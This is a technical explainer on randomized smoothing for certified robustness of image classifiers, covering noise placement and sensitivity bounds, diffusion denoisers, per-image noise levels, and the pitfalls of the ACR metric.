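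The correct class wins the vote by too little in 24% of new images and gets less than half of the vote in another 32%, so 56% fail in total. An agreement penalty is aimed at the first group, but it could make the second group worse by pulling the draws towards a wrong answer. The correct class also gets less than half of the vote in 24% of the training images, so the network also fits noisy images poorly. A sensible plan would be to try two draws with a penalty, and then a larger network or a denoiser.

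With 10,000 test draws, the number of draws barely limits certified accuracy, because few images have vote shares just above 0.84. With 100 draws and 99.9% confidence, an image would need 95 votes to certify the target radius. Many of the 18% of images with vote shares between 0.84 and 0.977 would then fail, and retraining the network would be the wrong response.

### When training cancels the noise

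If the noise enters after a layer of the network, these measurements can be misleadingly good because the weights have made the noise small relative to the signal. Suppose the first layer multiplies the image by a matrix $W$, noise is added, and the next layer multiplies the result by $V$. Making $W$ 100 times larger and $V$ 100 times smaller leaves the signal after $V$ unchanged but makes the noise there 100 times smaller. The later layers then receive an almost clean signal, which lowers the one-draw loss, so training tends to move the weights this way.

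Extra training draws don't prevent this. If the noise has almost no effect, all the draws agree, so averaging scores or penalizing disagreement still rewards the model for making the noise ineffective.

The quantity to control is the sensitivity of everything before the noise, which is the largest possible change in the output relative to the change in the image:

$$\Delta_{p,q} = \max_{x \ne x'} \frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|_q}{\|x-x'\|_p}$$

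Here $g$ is the part of the network before the noise, and $p$ and $q$ are the norms used to measure the two changes. For L2 distances, $p = q = 2$. If the sensitivity is 100, a certified radius of 1 at the noisy layer corresponds to a certified radius of only 0.01 in the image. Software that still assumes a sensitivity of 1 would falsely certify a radius of 1 in the image.

For L2 perturbations, PixelDP keeps the sensitivity at 1 by projecting the weight matrix after every gradient step. For some other norms, it rescales the matrix's rows or columns instead. The layers after the noise need no constraint, as long as no connection bypasses the noise.

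They recommend adding the noise early, because bounds for successive layers multiply together and become very loose, and some common layers have no convenient bound at all. Adding noise to the image itself avoids the problem, since no layer comes before the noise that training could scale up.

Training the network at several noise levels is a way to check for cancelled noise. If accuracy hardly falls as the noise rises, the sensitivity needs to be measured before any radius can be trusted.

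### The Vision Transformer study

Yan and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved PixelDP to Vision Transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers with a linear layer called the patch embedding, and combine information across patches in attention blocks. Standard attention has no overall limit on its sensitivity.

When Yan and colleagues added noise after the first attention block, accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, stayed close to the noise-free 97% at every noise level. The network had learned to compensate for the noise during training, and without a sensitivity bound they could not certify any predictions. So they moved the noise to directly after the patch embedding and reset that layer's sensitivity to 1 after every training step.

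This worked with Gaussian noise, but with Laplace noise the networks failed even at the lowest noise level. The problem was the constraint that PixelDP pairs with Laplace noise, which scales the layer so that the largest sum of absolute weights attached to any one colour channel is 1. Because a patch embedding has 3,072 such weights per channel, this scaling makes the signal tiny. By their measurement, the signal was 123 times weaker than it would be under the L2 constraint, and about 4% of the size of the noise.

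They then trained with the same Laplace noise under the L2 constraint. These are the accuracies on one noisy copy at the lowest noise level:

| Noise and constraint | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, L2 constraint | 84.8% | 56.2% | 95.2% |
| Laplace, PixelDP's constraint | 28.9% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Laplace, L2 constraint | 85.5% | 59.9% | 96.4% |

The 19.6% on SVHN is what a network gets by always predicting the most common digit. PixelDP's constraint is stricter than necessary. On CIFAR-10, replacing it with the exact sensitivity under the same measure of change brought accuracy back to 70.8%, so much of the failure came from a loose bound. The L2 constraint didn't fully prevent the failure either, because at the highest noise level the SVHN network still predicted the most common digit for every input.

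PixelDP's usual Laplace certificate doesn't apply under the L2 constraint, and a simple conversion would require about 111 times as much noise. Yan and colleagues avoided this increase by adapting an existing privacy result, which let them certify the repaired networks without retraining. One CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 69.1% at radius 0.02 and 64.3% at 0.03.

These are small radii, and adding noise to the image gave much higher certified accuracy in the same study. At radius 0.05, an image-noise network had a certified accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 51.7% for the repaired Laplace network, although their ordinary accuracies were almost the same (81.6% and 81.1%). Image noise is therefore the better choice for L2 perturbations when there is a choice of where to add the noise.

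The study also tested adversarial training, using Gaussian noise after the patch embedding. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, matched schedule | 64.7% | 45.0% | 32.7% |
| Noise and adversarial training | 66.6% | 53.3% | 43.4% |
| Noise only, longer schedule and stronger augmentation | 74.3% | 57.7% | 45.3% |

Adversarial training added 8.3 points at radius 0.05 and 10.7 at radius 0.10. At radius 0.15, the gains were 4.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.1 on SVHN. The SVHN network needed 300 epochs of noise training before the attacks started, because when it trained on both from the beginning, it predicted only the most common digit.

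"Matched budget" here means the same schedule and settings. Adversarial training still uses more computation, because searching for attacks takes extra network runs. The model in the bottom row was trained without attacks on 2.7 times the budget and did better at every radius. Depending on the number of attack steps, it may have used no more computation than adversarial training. The study shows that adversarial training helps on a fixed schedule, but longer noise training could be an equally good use of the same computation. Each result comes from a single training run.

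### Denoising before classification

If poor accuracy on noisy images limits certified accuracy, a denoiser can help more than extra draws. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoising network in front of a fixed, pretrained classifier. The certificate remains valid because the two networks together form another base classifier.

The classifier then needs no training on noise, but the denoiser does. One way to train it is to add a fresh noise draw to a clean image and penalise the squared difference between the denoised image and the original. Another is to penalise changes in the classifier's prediction, and this worked better in *Denoised Smoothing*. With a custom-trained denoiser, the method certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

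Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71.1% with a publicly available diffusion model, a type of network built to generate images, and a much stronger classifier. A diffusion model's training step picks a random noise level, mixes a clean image with one noise draw at that level, and trains the network to predict the noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

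Smoothing at noise level $\sigma$ uses the step $t$ for which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$. The noisy image is scaled to match that step and denoised once. Certification then proceeds as usual, with a new noise draw and a new denoising run for every vote.

Training the denoiser also uses one noise draw, but without the mismatch between training and voting that affects classifiers. The denoiser restores one noisy copy at a time, and the squared error measures how well it does so. However, the best output under squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. With heavy noise, this average is blurred and may lack details that the classifier needs.

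Training the denoiser on a wide range of noise levels made the classifier much more accurate on denoised images. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the classifier got 60.1% of them right with a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

Denoising doesn't make it pointless to train the classifier. Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers on images that they had noised and then denoised. These are the best certified accuracies over three noise levels on CIFAR-10:

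| Classifier behind the denoiser | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, as it was | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Same network, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Vision Transformer with extra data, as it was | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Same transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Fine-tuning the wide residual network added 6 to 10 points without any outside data. On ImageNet, where Carlini and colleagues didn't fine-tune, the method beat earlier work by 14 points at radius 0.5 but trailed it at radius 3, with 13.1% against 23.4%. They suspect that the denoiser adds features of the wrong class when the noise is heavy.

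In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to errors in the predicted noise. The denoised image equals the clean image plus $\sigma$ times the error, so the same error distorts the image more at higher noise levels. They take one noise draw, adjust it in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and fine-tune the classifier on the denoised result.

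On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the original classifier reached 45.2% certified accuracy, fine-tuning on random draws reached 57.0%, and fine-tuning on adjusted draws reached 62.8%. About two thirds of the gain came from plain one-draw training. On ImageNet at radius 1, the figures were 54%, 59% and 64%, but they come from only 100 test images. Hedayatnia and colleagues justify the random-draw version with the same Jensen bound as earlier work, and their argument has the same gap.

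Later work has tried pipelines that need more computation and pipelines that need less. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses many guided denoising steps and still describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as steep. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that works with the internal features of pretrained networks. It runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines, although diffusion pipelines have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet. By the same paper's timings, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser takes about 8.5 times as long as plain smoothing. This extra time is needed at every certification, while extra training draws add no time after training.

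### Choosing a noise level for each image

A single noise level suits some images better than others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) uses a second network, the variance estimator, to choose the level for each image from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

An attacker might change the image so that the estimator picks a different level. The method therefore smooths the estimator as well and certifies its choice within some radius $R_\sigma$. Inside that radius the noise level stays the same, so the usual theorem applies to the classifier and gives a radius $R_c$. The whole system is certified up to

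$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c)$$

Each of the two certificates can fail, so the method splits the allowed failure probability between them.

Choosing the wrong level does more harm on some images than on others. It reduces the radius by only 0.1 for an image with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at the three levels, but by 1.6 for an image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0. The estimator's training target therefore gives each level a weight that grows with its radius, instead of marking one level as correct and the others as wrong.

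The results are less impressive than the idea. These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with the same denoiser and pretrained classifier throughout:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for all images | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 for all images | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1 for all images | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
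| Chosen for each image | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |

At every radius in the table, some fixed noise level beats the adaptive system, and σ = 0.5 alone beats it at every radius up to 1.5. Fine-tuning the classifier raised the adaptive result at radius 0.5 to 45.3%, which is better than the 39.2% of an earlier adaptive method but still below the fixed noise level without fine-tuning. The pattern is the same on ImageNet.

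A likely reason is that the estimator has to work under noise at least as heavy as the highest level on the list, so its choice is often hard to certify. The system also took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. Using it makes sense when one classifier must give useful certificates over a wide range of radii. For a single target radius, a well-chosen fixed level is simpler and, on this evidence, better.

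### What a higher ACR can hide

Much of the evidence for training with several draws consists of a higher ACR. Sun and colleagues show why this can mislead. Imagine equal numbers of cats and dogs, and compare a classifier that always says "cat" with one that gives the correct class 90% of the vote on every image. At σ = 1, the ACR ranks them like this:

| Test draws | Always "cat" | 90% of the vote on every image |
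|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 draws, the useless classifier always has the higher certified accuracy. The constant SVHN network in the Vision Transformer study benefits similarly, certifying 19.6% of images at any radius the test allows. Yan and colleagues therefore advise reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

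The problem also affects real training methods. Partway through training at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues discarded the images whose correct class had less than 40% of the vote, a fifth of the training set. With four draws per step, this alone raised the ACR from 0.562 to 0.627, a larger gain than the 0.037 from going from one draw to four on the ordinary loss.

The gain was real, since certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 23.7% to 29.0% while accuracy at radius 0 barely moved. With all their changes combined, however, the ACR reached 0.760 but accuracy at radius 0 fell to 59.3%. A higher ACR can therefore mean better robustness at a useful radius, or more robustness on easy images and worse results on hard ones, and the ACR alone isn't enough to tell which.

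In their survey of 13 papers on smoothing, seven claimed the best results on the strength of ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. Applied to their CIFAR-10 results, this gives:

| Radius | Ordinary loss, 4 draws | Consistency penalty, 2 draws | MACER, 16 draws | Their method, 4 draws |
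|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 75.8% | 78.7% | 76.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 67.4% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 57.5% | 55.9% | 59.3% |
| 1 | 23.8% | 35.9% | 34.0% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 22.9% | 23.8% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 16.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 11.6% | 13.8% | 16.1% |

The ordinary loss is best at radius 0, nearly level at 0.25, and far behind at larger radii. Among the other methods, more draws don't always give better results. Training with two draws and a penalty beats MACER, which uses 16 draws, at radii 0.5 and 1, but loses by one to two points at larger radii. Training with four draws and a search for difficult noise gives the best results from radius 0.25 upwards. A claim that many-draw training "improves robustness" should specify the radius and rest on a comparison in which only the number of draws changes.

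### How many draws to use

The first step is choosing the noise level. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results of Sun and colleagues, the best noise level for radii of 0.5 and 1 was usually about half the radius. Starting at half the target radius on other data is a judgement based on those measurements. When the target is large, the next noise level up is also worth testing.

**One draw** is enough when the target radius is small compared with σ, or when computation allows only one network run per image. It is also the right starting point when the majority vote is wrong on many training images, because agreement between draws won't fix wrong answers. Measurements support this, since penalties and searches lower accuracy at radius 0 and fine-tuning behind a denoiser gains a lot from single draws. Using spare computation first for a larger network, longer training or a denoiser is a judgement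 rather than a measured result. Four draws with the ordinary loss are a reasonable alternative at moderate noise, provided they beat a one-draw run with the same total computation.

**Two draws with a consistency penalty** are the best default when training can take about twice as long and the target radius is between one and two σ. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a penalty weight of 10 gave large gains at both ends of that range and lowered accuracy at radius 0 by about one point. This weight will probably suit other datasets, but that is a judgement, so accuracy at radius 0 should be monitored as the weight increases.

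**More than two draws** may be worth using at radii above two σ if training can take five or more times as long. MACER, with 16 draws, did about two points better than two draws with a penalty at radii 2 and 2.5, but the two methods differ in more than the number of draws. There is stronger evidence for searching for difficult noise or difficult images, so it seems better to add a search before going beyond four draws.

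The option that looks best is worth confirming with two runs that use the same total computation, compared at the target radius on images kept out of training. Certified accuracy typically varied by a few tenths of a point across three runs of Sun and colleagues' method. A test on 1,000 images has a sampling error of up to 1.6 points, so a one-point gain would need a larger test set to justify doubling the number of draws.
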